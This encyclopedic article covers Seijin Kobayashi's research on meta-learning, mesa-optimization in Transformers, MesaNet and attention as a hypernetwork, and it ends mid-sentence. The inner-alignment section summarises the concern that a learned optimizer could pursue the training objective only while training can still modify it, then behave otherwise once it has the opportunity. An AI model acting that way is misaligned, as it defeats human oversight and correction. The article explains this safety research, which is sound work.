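# Seijin Kobayashi on mesa-optimization algorithms learned inside Transformers

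## Who is Seijin Kobayashi, and what is mesa-optimization?

Seijin Kobayashi is a machine-learning researcher who worked at ETH Zürich and later joined Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. Most of Kobayashi's early papers are about systems that learn how to learn. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), a later paper by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, also bears on a question in AI safety. Kobayashi is the fourth of its twelve authors. The paper reports that small Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can learn an optimization algorithm that runs inside the network, even when trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

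That result was relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had warned that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective nobody chose, though they called their analysis speculative. The 2023 paper offered a case small enough for researchers to examine the trained network's inner workings and look for the optimizer.

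Kobayashi's views are known only through papers written with others. No public statement by Kobayashi on AI risk is known, and readers can learn very little from the papers about how Kobayashi sees the danger. Johannes von Oswald, the lead author, explained the 2023 work to a safety audience in *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023), a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He cautioned that the group had studied the question only in a "very, very toyish setting".

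### Career

The affiliations on Kobayashi's papers show a move from ETH Zürich to Google. In July 2020 Kobayashi was at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to both the University of Zürich and ETH Zürich. The September 2023 version of the mesa-optimization paper lists ETH Zürich, and the October 2024 revision lists both ETH and Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, December 2025) lists only Google. Kobayashi is its first author and one of five "core contributors".

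The entry for Seijin Kobayashi in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, begins in 2018 with a journal article on using machine learning to detect defects in wheels. A co-authorship database lists at least 20 papers up to 2025. It has a category for doctoral theses but shows none for Kobayashi, so the affiliations printed on the papers are the most reliable guide to Kobayashi's career.

João Sacramento and Johannes von Oswald worked with Kobayashi on the 2020 hypernetwork paper, both 2021 papers on learning across tasks, the mesa-optimization paper and the 2025 paper. The ideas below therefore come from a group that worked together for years and should not be credited to any one member.

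### Training a network, and training it to learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers choose a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves each weight a small step that way, and repeats.

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 illustrates the procedure, if we assume that each number is *w* times the one before. It contains three training examples: 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 4, and 4 leads to 8. Least squares picks the *w* that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, (2 − *w*)² + (4 − 2*w*)² + (8 − 4*w*)². That *w* is the sum of the products of each input and its target (42) divided by the sum of the squared inputs (21). So *w* is 2, and the next number should be 16.

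Gradient descent reaches the same answer gradually. If *w* starts at 0, the loss is half the sum of squares, and the step size is 0.01, the first step gives *w* = 0.42 and the second gives about 0.75. If the items in the sequence are vectors (lists of numbers), *w* becomes a matrix *W* and both methods still work. Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, which makes the answer less sensitive to noise. The problem is then called "regularized".

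Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks, rather than the usual one, so that it learns new ones quickly. Much of Kobayashi's work in Zürich was on meta-learning or something close to it, and it used hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of other networks.

Kobayashi shared equal credit with Sacramento and von Oswald, the first two authors, on *Economical ensembles with hypernetworks* (2020). An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. It is usually more accurate than a single network, but ten networks need ten times the resources. The group had all ten members share one hypernetwork, *θ*, and gave each only its own short vector, *e*, so that a layer's weights are *W* = *θe*. They trained one model for 120 of 200 passes over the data and then split it into ten by adding noise to *e*. The whole ensemble had about 36.1 million parameters, slightly fewer than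 one standard network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, a test of sorting small images into 100 classes, accuracy rose from 82.5% for one such model to 83.0% for ten. Ten networks trained separately reached 83.6%, so the shared version achieved about half of the gain.

The group then reworked the idea in *Neural networks with late-phase weights*, published at the ICLR conference in 2021. Kobayashi, von Oswald and Sacramento again shared first authorship, according to the Institute of Neuroinformatics' notice *Two new papers from the Grewe group*. The new version still makes several copies of a small subset of the weights late in training, but it averages them into one network at the end. The finished model therefore takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, and it generalized better on standard image and text benchmarks.

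*Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021), which Kobayashi co-authored, uses hypernetworks to reduce forgetting. A network that learns tasks one after another tends to lose the earlier ones, because training on new tasks overwrites the weights that the old tasks relied on. The hypernetwork takes a short vector representing a task and outputs a probability distribution over the weights suited to that task. While it learns a new task, a penalty keeps its outputs for the old tasks close to what they were before. The experiments showed virtually no forgetting. Task inference still limited performance, because at test time the system had to work out from its own uncertainty which task an input belonged to, and it often could not do so reliably.

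The paper closest to the later question is *Learning where to learn* (2021), by von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues. It builds on MAML, a well-known meta-learning method with two nested loops. The inner loop starts from a shared set of weights and takes a few gradient steps on a handful of examples from one task. The outer loop then changes the starting weights so that the network does well on other examples from the same task after those steps.

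The group added a learned on-off switch for each weight that controls whether the inner loop can change it. A switch tends to turn off where fitting the handful of examples makes the network worse on the others. On a standard test with five classes of image and five examples of each, accuracy rose from 63.2% for plain MAML to 67.0%, with about three quarters of the weights frozen, most of them in the early layers.

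People wrote the learning procedure in each of these systems. In MAML, a programmer chose gradient descent as the inner loop, and the outer loop only tunes where it starts and which weights it updates. The 2023 paper concerns the case where nobody writes an inner loop.

### Transformers and in-context learning

A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, while in the simplest 2023 experiments each item in the sequence is a vector of numbers. The network keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the current position to predict the next item. One full pass through the layers is called a forward pass.

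Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three matrices set during training, producing a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, so tokens whose keys closely match the query contribute most. Attention layers alternate with small networks that process each position separately.

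Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the update is a plain weighted sum, Σ *vᵢ*(*kᵢ* · *q*), where *q* is the current query and *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the key and value of token *i*. This equals (Σ *vᵢkᵢ*ᵀ)*q*. The layer builds the matrix in parentheses entirely from the tokens in the current sequence, and the matrix acts on the query just as the weights of a small linear model would. In his talk, von Oswald called such weights "fast weights". They change with every sequence, while the trained weights stay fixed.

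That distinction helps with a well-known puzzle about language models. A model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will usually supply the French. It does better with the examples than without them, although its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning, and any learning that takes place must happen in the activations during the forward pass.

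Several groups had already studied the effect by training Transformers for it directly. Each training sequence was a small labelled dataset followed by a test input, and the loss measured the error on the test answer. The resulting networks implemented algorithms close to gradient descent, and in some cases exactly gradient descent. This was deliberate meta-learning, because the training objective rewarded only learning from examples. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token, and von Oswald and colleagues wanted to know whether this alone would produce an internal learning algorithm.

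### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

The name for such an algorithm comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are also products of optimization that don't optimize anything themselves.

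Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization algorithm, that learned algorithm is a mesa-optimizer, and the quantity it optimizes is the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa", which they say is Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". In meta-optimization, such as MAML, the assigned task is to optimize, whereas mesa-optimization can arise under any task where running an optimizer helps. Even so, they singled out meta-learning as the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. They meant networks that, after training on many varied tasks, adapt to a new one without retraining.

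They worried about the mesa-objective because programmers write only the training loss, and training keeps whatever mesa-objective scored well in the situations that came up. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors in a maze, and every door it sees during training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the objects, and do so just as skilfully. They also pointed to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans sometimes decide not to have children. They offered this as an analogy and warned that it would not hold up under close scrutiny.

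"Risks from Learned Optimization" named the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the training objective "inner alignment". Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. The paper's greatest concern was a capable mesa-optimizer that understands the training objective and serves it only while training can still modify it. Testing might never expose such a system, since it would behave well until it had a good opportunity to do otherwise. The paper described the conditions under which mesa-optimizers appear as "very poorly understood", and allowed that preventing mesa-optimizers altogether might be better than aligning them.

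von Oswald and colleagues took over the word for something much more specific. Their hypothesis is that a Transformer trained on next-token prediction goes through two steps in its forward pass: it constructs an internal learning objective out of the sequence so far, and then it finds a solution to that objective by optimization. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, this would mean that a network whose weights no longer change pairs each number with its successor, fits *w* to the pairs, and only then outputs 16.

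## Do Transformers learn an optimizer by predicting the next token?

To test this hypothesis, von Oswald and colleagues trained small Transformers on artificial sequences whose rules they knew. They worked out on paper how a Transformer could fit a model to such a sequence, then looked for that algorithm inside the trained networks.

Johannes von Oswald, Eyvind Niklasson and Maximilian Schlegel contributed equally to the first version, from September 2023, and are its first three authors. Von Oswald and colleagues gave a talk on the work at an ICLR workshop in 2024. The October 2024 revision has thirteen authors, with Kobayashi still fourth. It adds two harder kinds of sequence, a control experiment in which no optimizer appears, and closer comparisons between whole networks and the proposed algorithm.

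### The sequences

In the main experiments, each item is a vector of ten numbers. To make a sequence, the researchers draw a random first item and a random matrix *W*, then repeatedly multiply the latest item by *W* and add a little noise to get the next one. *W* is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. This keeps the items from shrinking toward zero or growing out of control.

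Each sequence has a new *W*, so storing one matrix in the network's weights doesn't help. The network has to infer the current *W* from the items so far in the sequence.

The revision also covers partially observed systems. The hidden state has 15 numbers and each observation has 5, so a single observation is not enough to predict the next. In a third, nonlinear kind of sequence, a small neural network transforms each item before the matrix acts on it.

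The control experiment used the same *W* for every sequence. The trained networks predicted far better than any of the optimization algorithms, which could learn only from the current sequence. The researchers found almost no sign of the proposed optimizer inside the networks. Memorizing *W* is enough to predict well in this case, so the networks don't need to learn an optimizer.

The result also depends on the kind of matrix. When the first version used matrices that shrink the items over time, a single attention layer did much better than a plain gradient step. The layer's weights included a gradient-descent term, but other terms were about as large. The researchers expected the statistics of the data to affect whether such algorithms emerge.

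### The algorithm, step by step

The standard way to predict such a sequence is least squares on the pairs of neighbouring items. With Φ as the fitted matrix, to keep it apart from the true *W*, the error to minimize is:

*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*sᵢ₊₁* − Φ*sᵢ*‖²

Each pair consists of an input, *sᵢ*, and a target, *sᵢ₊₁*, but each token initially holds only its own item. In the proposed algorithm, the first attention layer copies the previous item into each token, so the token holds both an input and its target.

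Proposition 1 states that one linear attention layer can then take one step of gradient descent on *L*. If Φ starts at zero, a step of size η gives Φ = η Σ *sᵢ₊₁sᵢ*ᵀ. Applying this Φ to the current item *sₜ* gives the prediction η Σ *sᵢ₊₁*(*sᵢ* · *sₜ*). Linear attention computes this sum if its keys are the inputs *sᵢ*, its values are the targets *sᵢ₊₁* and its query is the current item *sₜ*.

The sequence 1, 2, 4 gives the model "next = Φ × current" two pairs to fit, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The slope of the error is 5Φ − 10. At Φ = 0 the slope is −10, so a step of size 0.1 moves Φ to 1. The slope there is −5, so a second step moves Φ to 1.5. Least squares solves directly for the point where the slope is zero, Φ = 2.

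| Method | Φ | Prediction for the item after 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 4 |
| Two gradient steps | 1.5 | 6 |
| Least squares | 2 | 8 |

The attention layer gets the first row without representing Φ explicitly. Its keys are 1 and 2, its values are 2 and 4, and its query is 4, so it outputs 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) × 4 = 4.

Each token in a next-token predictor can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Under that restriction, stacking the construction across layers gives an unusual optimizer that should do worse than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer.

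Proposition 2 describes a better use of depth. The early layers transform the current item, and the last layer takes a single gradient step. The ideal transformation replaces *sₜ* with (Σ *sᵢsᵢ*ᵀ + *I*/λ)⁻¹*sₜ*, where *I* is the identity matrix and 1/λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This transformation, called preconditioning, evens out the steep and shallow directions of the error, so that one step reaches the regularized least-squares answer. Attention layers can't invert a matrix directly, but they can approximate the result with a series of multiplications and additions that gets closer with each layer.

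In the example, the squared inputs sum to 5. With no penalty, the ideal preconditioning turns the current item, 4, into 4/5 = 0.8. The last layer multiplies this by 2·1 + 4·2 = 10 and predicts 8. The early layers can approach 0.8 by starting from *x* = 0 and repeatedly adding 0.1 × (4 − 5*x*), which gives 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. The prediction is 4 after one round and 6 after two, the same as after one and two gradient steps.

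The algorithm needs only small changes to handle harder sequences. When the inputs show only part of the system, the early layers have to combine several past observations in each token. The researchers used five in their own version of the algorithm. For nonlinear sequences, the small networks between the attention layers can first transform the items so that the attention layers only have to solve a linear fit.

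### What the trained networks do

In the simplest test, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer only to predict the next token, using tokens that already held neighbouring items. After training, its weights followed the pattern in Proposition 1. Over five training runs its loss was about 0.89, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for one gradient step with the best step size. When the researchers set the gradient-descent terms to zero, the loss rose above 1.7. They also averaged the trained weights with weights built from the theory, and the resulting layer worked about as well as the original. This is the firmest result in the paper, because the theory accounts for nearly everything the layer computes and the researchers checked it by changing the weights.

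Deeper networks were harder to interpret. In a six-layer linear model, 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy, which shows that the learned computation is simple. But the researchers found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimizer.

They then used linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. One probe predicted the next item, and the other predicted the preconditioned current item from Proposition 2. Both became more accurate in deeper layers and later in the sequence.

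The researchers then trained standard seven-layer Transformers with softmax attention, which received single items and had to form the pairs themselves. Heads in the first layer attended to the current item and the one before it, as the theory predicts. The preconditioned item became gradually easier to decode over the early layers, while the next item became much easier to decode at the last layer. This order fits an algorithm that preconditions first and takes its gradient step at the end.

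The probe for the preconditioned item gives stronger evidence of a learned optimizer than the probe for the next item. A network has no obvious reason to compute the preconditioned item unless it is solving something like least squares, whereas any network that predicts well must get closer to the next item at some point, whatever its method. Still, a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

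The revision adds two tests that depend less on probes. For each softmax layer, the researchers trained a linear attention layer to imitate its outputs, then swapped it in. The softmax layers after the first behaved almost linearly, so a theory of linear attention is relevant to them. The researchers also compared whole networks with the algorithm. As the sequence grew longer, the error of three-layer and seven-layer Transformers fell much as it did for three and seven steps of the algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm for accuracy rather than resemblance to the networks, so fitting alone doesn't explain the match.

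The induction head, a simpler mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, shares the first half of this process. It also relies on an earlier layer that copies each token's predecessor, but it then finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. After 1, 2, 4 it has nothing to copy, because 4 has not appeared before, while a fitted model can still predict 8. An earlier paper by von Oswald and others, not including Kobayashi, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), suggested that induction heads might be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

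### Moving the optimizer to another task

If the networks have learned a general way to fit data, it should work on problems other than the one they trained on. The researchers gave regression tasks to the Transformers trained on linear sequences, without changing their weights. Each prompt was a list *x₁*, *y₁*, *x₂*, *y₂* and so on, where every *y* is the same matrix times the *x* before it. Each new *x* is random and independent of the preceding *y*.

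The networks did learn from the examples, but their error rose over the first few before it began to fall. The first layer pairs every item with its neighbour, whatever the task, so it produces false pairs, such as *y₁* with *x₂*, as well as correct ones, such as *x₁* with *y₁*. Nearly half the internal training set is wrong. Ordinary least squares showed the same rise and fall when the researchers gave it the same mixture of pairs, which suggests that the false pairs caused the initial rise, not the way the networks fit them.

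More examples don't fully fix this. The false pairs contain only noise, and their inputs are as large as those of the true pairs, so least squares on the mixture converges to about half the true matrix.

The researchers reduced the damage without changing the network's weights. They trained a single extra vector to place between consecutive examples, and the error dropped considerably. A learned prefix of 20 vectors at the start of the prompt helped further. The networks could also learn a second regression task after the first within the same prompt, although nobody had trained them to switch tasks.

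### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to language models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two main accounts of in-context learning. In one, the Transformer runs something like gradient descent on the examples. In the other, it performs Bayesian inference, using the examples to update its estimate of what process is producing the text.

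Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the first account on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They objected that the earlier studies had trained Transformers directly for in-context learning, while language models learn from ordinary text. Showing that some weights would carry out gradient descent does not show that ordinary training produces them. Shen and colleagues also doubted that real weights could look like the hand-built ones, because more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's query and key matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices are much denser.

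The mesa-optimization paper answers part of the first objection, since its networks trained only on next-item prediction. However, the researchers chose sequences for which regression is the best way to predict, and nobody knows how far that holds for text. The point about zeros is weaker. Even in the toy Transformers, the tidy pattern blurs once the network learns its own way of representing the items, so dense weights don't rule out the algorithm.

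Another argument is that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while LLaMA's predictions depend on the order. Shen and colleagues put eight examples into ten different orders and found that the predictions varied a good deal. They varied more than those of copies fine-tuned (trained further) on the same examples, even when the training method depended on order. This is good evidence against plain batch gradient descent on the labelled examples. It is less of a problem for the optimizer in the 2023 paper, which pairs each item with its neighbour, because reordering the examples changes the false pairs and therefore the answer.

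The most direct comparison tested in-context learning against fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The ten most likely next tokens differed more between the two methods than between in-context learning runs with the examples in a different order. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave 42% accuracy. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly the accuracy in-context learning achieved with far fewer.

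These results make it hard to believe that LLaMA does the equivalent of fine-tuning itself, but they don't rule out a smaller optimizer that fits a temporary model in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried updating only the value matrix of one layer, where earlier work suggested such a model might be, and still found a mismatch. They couldn't test every part of the network, though, and they called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

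Other critics accept that Transformers learn an optimizer but dispute that it is gradient descent. Deqing Fu and colleagues, for example, argued in 2023 that Transformers learn higher-order methods, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Proposition 2 is already close to this view. For a squared error, the matrix it inverts is the curvature, so with perfect preconditioning its last step is a step of Newton's method, the classic higher-order algorithm. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* had also reported a learned "curvature correction", and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) described learned preconditioning. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much closer each layer brings the network to the least-squares answer, and whether a series like the one in Proposition 2 can account for that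 speed.

Von Oswald later helped produce evidence against a close match between Transformers and any textbook algorithm. In a 2025 paper in TMLR, Usman Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues altered prompts to force a Transformer trained on linear regression into a chosen wrong answer. Prompts that worked against the Transformers did not reliably work against one-step gradient descent or least squares, or vice versa. They also transferred poorly between larger Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Two networks can apparently reach similar accuracy on ordinary inputs by different methods, so matching an algorithm's outputs on those inputs doesn't show that a network runs that algorithm.

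More recent theory extends the analogy to more realistic networks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding context to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a Transformer block's output as making a small, specific change to its weights. The changes made as tokens arrive can be written as steps of gradient descent, but Dherin and colleagues point out that this is true of any sequence of additive changes. Their result holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network, so it can't by itself show that training produced an optimizer. They recover real gradient descent on a squared error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, the case that Proposition 1 also covers.

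Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can combine the answers and scores in a way that resembles a standard reinforcement-learning update, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Neither paper finds a least-squares solver inside a language model trained on text.

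In the 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and found copying heads in the first layer. This copying fits the first step of their algorithm, but induction heads also depend on it. The researchers wrote that their language experiments were "not sufficient" to show mesa-optimization in standard Transformers, and they thought it unlikely that solving least-squares problems by gradient descent explains trained Transformers in general. They claim to have found the algorithm only in controlled settings, where they had made the data and knew what a good optimizer would compute.

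## What do MesaNet and the related papers show about attention?

The Transformers in the 2023 experiments needed several layers to approximate a least-squares fit. If least squares is the right computation, one layer that does it exactly should work better than several that approximate it. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed the mesa-layer, which replaces attention with a layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. The layer also let them test their hypothesis again, because a network that already fits a model to its input should benefit from a better way of fitting it.

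### The mesa-layer

A mesa-layer treats the keys and values so far as a training set, finds the matrix Φ that best turns keys into values, and applies Φ to the current query. At every position it minimizes:

½ Σ ‖*vᵢ* − Φ*kᵢ*‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

Training sets the strength of the penalty, 1/λ. The problem has an exact solution, so the layer's output is:

(Σ *vᵢkᵢ*ᵀ)(Σ *kᵢkᵢ*ᵀ + *I*/λ)⁻¹*q*

Linear attention uses only the first bracket. If many keys point the same way, it adds up all their values and gives too large an answer for a query in that direction, which the inverse corrects.

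A very strong penalty removes the correction. As λ approaches zero, the penalty *I*/λ becomes much larger than the sum over keys, so the inverse approaches λ*I* and the output approaches linear attention multiplied by λ. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, the first bracket is 10, the sum over keys is 5 and the query is 4. With no penalty, the layer outputs 10/5 × 4 = 8, the correct next item. With a penalty of 5, it outputs 10/10 × 4 = 4. With a penalty of 995, it outputs 0.04, almost exactly λ times the 40 that linear attention gives.

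When each token already held two neighbouring items, a single mesa-layer predicted the linear sequences better than six layers of linear attention. When tokens held single items, the researchers put a softmax attention layer before the mesa-layer to do the copying. On all three kinds of sequence, this two-layer hybrid beat every other model they tried, including seven-layer Transformers. Standard Transformers came closer to the hybrid's error as they got deeper, as expected if extra layers improve an approximation to least squares. This is only moderate evidence for that explanation, because any improving predictor would approach the same error on sequences that suit least squares.

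The first mesa-layer was too slow for large models. To avoid inverting a matrix from scratch at every token, it updated the previous inverse, *R*, with a classic method called recursive least squares:

*Rₜ* = *Rₜ₋₁* − (*Rₜ₋₁kₜkₜ*ᵀ*Rₜ₋₁*) / (1 + *kₜ*ᵀ*Rₜ₋₁kₜ*)

With λ = 1 and the keys 1 and 2, *R* goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6. Each value depends on the one before, so the computer has to process the sequence one token at a time. AI chips get their speed from large matrix multiplications that cover many tokens at once, and the researchers knew of no way to compute these inverses in parallel.

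The method also worked poorly with forget gates, which most modern alternatives to attention have. A forget gate is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the stored information before each new token arrives. In recursive least squares, a small gate value can make the inverse grow without limit, and the penalty fades exponentially as the sequence goes on. At about 400 million weights, the original layer trained roughly ten times more slowly than its successor and predicted text about 23% worse, because it had to run without forget gates.

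### How MesaNet works

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that keeps the overall design of a Transformer but replaces attention with a new version of the mesa-layer. Kobayashi is the third of the paper's 17 authors, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026.

The paper's subtitle describes the method as "locally optimal test-time training". Test-time training means that part of the model keeps learning while it processes an input. Linear attention, with its fast weights, already fits this description. DeltaNet, a related design, takes one gradient step on the squared error for the newest key and value. A mesa-layer is optimal in that it instead finds the best fit to all the keys and values so far. The fit is only locally optimal because each layer solves its own regression problem, which does not directly involve predicting the next word. Ordinary training has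 to make those problems useful by setting how tokens become keys, values and queries.

The layer carries two matrices from token to token:

*Gₜ* = γ*ₜGₜ₋₁* + β*ₜvₜkₜ*ᵀ and *Hₜ* = γ*ₜHₜ₋₁* + β*ₜkₜkₜ*ᵀ

γ is the forget gate, and β controls how much weight the new token gets. The output is *Gₜ*(*Hₜ* + Λ)⁻¹*qₜ*, where Λ is a fixed penalty that no longer fades. Both matrices stay the same size however long the text is, which makes MesaNet a recurrent network. A Transformer's memory grows with every token because it stores all the earlier keys and values.

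MesaNet uses an iterative solver, the conjugate gradient method, to approximate the vector *x* that satisfies (*Hₜ* + Λ)*x* = *qₜ* without computing the inverse. The solver starts from a guess, measures the remaining error, moves *x* in a direction *p* that reduces it, and repeats. Each round needs only the product *Hₜp* and some vector arithmetic that takes little compute. If we ignore the gates, this product is Σ *kᵢ*(*kᵢ* · *p*), which is linear attention with the keys used as the values.

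This makes parallel training possible. Existing fast code for linear attention with forget gates cuts a sequence into chunks, stores the matrices only at the chunk boundaries, and processes every position within a chunk at once. MesaNet runs the same kind of computation in each round of the solver, so it refines the solutions for all positions in a chunk in parallel. The vector *x* is the preconditioned item from the 2023 theory, which MesaNet finds within a single layer.

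Each round of MesaNet's solver adds roughly as much arithmetic as gated linear attention, which is what the layer becomes with no rounds. The researchers trained with 30 rounds. When they cut the number equally across all solvers after training, predictions got worse, especially late in the sequence. Letting each solver stop once its error was small enough worked much better, matching the accuracy of 30 rounds with an average of about nine. In most layers, only one or two attention heads had problems that became harder as the text grew longer, and these heads often discarded very little earlier information. MesaNet therefore uses more computation on some inputs than on others, but the researchers still call the extra arithmetic its biggest shortcoming.

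Some text could still cause problems for the solver. Computer code often contains long runs of blank tokens, which repeatedly add the same key to *H*. The researchers called this "screaming at your language model". They stabilized training by keeping the forget gate slightly below 1 in such cases and setting a minimum penalty.

### How MesaNet compares with a Transformer

von Oswald and colleagues trained models with about 140 million, 440 million and 940 million weights on 15 or 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of text. These are small models by current standards. Every model used the same Transformer-style design around its attention or recurrent layer, saw the same data in the same order, and had its own tuned learning rate. That makes the layers easy to compare, but it may put some recurrent designs at a disadvantage, since their inventors had tuned the rest of the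 network to suit them.

The table gives results for the largest models after training on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The two perplexity columns average different sets of texts, so values can be compared only within a column. Recall is the share of questions answered correctly from a passage in the prompt, and BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation.

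| Model | Perplexity, up to 2,048 tokens | Perplexity, up to about 4,000 tokens | Recall | French to English, 50 examples (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 14.58 | 18.68 | 37.7% | 5.8 |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 12.02 | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 11.75 | 39.5% | 11.3 |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 11.67 | 41.8% | 11.6 |
| Transformer | 13.79 | 60.51 | 52.3% | 19.1 |

MesaNet matched the Transformer's average perplexity at the training length of 2,048 tokens, but it predicted better than the Transformer for roughly the first 500 tokens and worse towards the end. A hybrid that alternated mesa-layers with Hawk, a simpler recurrent layer that is good at short range, had slightly better average perplexity than both.

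The Transformer's performance collapsed at 4,000 tokens, but it had never trained on text that long. A Transformer restricted to the latest 1,024 tokens scored 11.98, close to MesaNet, and at 32,000 tokens it beat MesaNet on some texts. Low perplexity on a long document therefore doesn't show that a model uses the distant parts of it.

The Transformer clearly won on recall, which tests this more directly. In one test, based on documents about medical devices, the answer was usually near the start of a passage of around 2,000 tokens. The Transformer found it 71% of the time and MesaNet 33%. A Transformer can look back at the whole passage after reading the question, whereas a recurrent network such as MesaNet can use only what it kept in memory beforehand.

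Tests of finding a planted fact in filler text gave similar results. In 2,048 tokens of repetitive filler, both models found the fact more than 99% of the time. When the filler was real essays, the Transformer found it 98% of the time and MesaNet 67%. At 4,096 tokens, the Transformer never found it in either kind of filler, while MesaNet found it 95% of the time in repetitive text and 18% in essays. The essay scores varied widely with the kind of fact planted.

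MesaNet did better than the Transformer at unscrambling words from 100 examples, with 10.1% correct against 7.0%. Results on common-sense reasoning were less informative, because a Transformer limited to four tokens at a time scored 49.6% on one group of popular tests, compared with 51.6% for the full Transformer. On the tests where access to more tokens did help, MesaNet scored 45.0% and the full Transformer 45.5%.

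The 2023 experiments left open whether regression is useful for predicting real text. These results suggest that it is, though the gain over Gated DeltaNet, which takes only a single step per token, is modest. They don't show that ordinary Transformers learn to do regression on text, because people wrote MesaNet's optimizer and training supplied only the problems for it to solve. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction when they relate their work to Hubinger and colleagues, writing that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

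The built-in optimizer doesn't always help, either. In a small experiment, MesaNet learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s, but only with forget gates that could go negative. Negative gates can leave the regression problem without a proper solution unless the penalty is very large. A very large penalty turns the layer back into linear attention, so MesaNet solved the task with its optimizer effectively switched off.

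### Attention as a hypernetwork

Fitting a model to the input is one way for attention to adapt to a new task. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, studied another, in which a network reuses operations it learned during training. They began by rearranging the formula for attention with several heads. Let *aₕⱼ* be the score that head *h* gives to token *j* for the current query, and let *Mₕ* be the product of that head's value and output matrices. The layer's output is then:

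Σ*ⱼ* (Σ*ₕ aₕⱼMₕ*) *eⱼ*

The inner sum is a matrix applied to token *j*. The scores across heads form a short code that determines this matrix, so the layer works like a hypernetwork. Suppose one head's matrix copies a vector and another's reverses its sign. The code (1, 0) then copies token *j*, (0, 1) reverses its sign, and (½, ½) gives zero. Each query-key pair has its own code, so one layer can apply different operations to different tokens.

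This is only algebra, and it holds for untrained networks too. To find out whether trained networks use the codes, the researchers tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. One task used fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true and operations such as "and" and "or" work on numbers between 0 and 1. Given examples of a function built from several logical terms, the network had to compute the function's value for a new input. The researchers kept some combinations of terms out of training. The codes predicted which terms the network was computing even in these held-out combinations, so it seems to have reused codes from training.

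They also made a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test where people complete a three-by-three grid of patterns. Numbers replace the drawings, and each feature of a panel follows its own rule along the row, such as staying constant or rising by a fixed amount. Again, the test grids combined known rules in new ways. Larger models trained on more data solved more of these grids, and their codes became organized by the rule in use.

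A code could reflect the rule without helping the network apply it, so the researchers also changed the mechanism. Their variant, HYLA (hypernetwork linear attention), uses the code to build two matrices for each token and puts a nonlinear function φ between them:

Σ*ⱼ Aⱼ* φ(*Bⱼeⱼ*)

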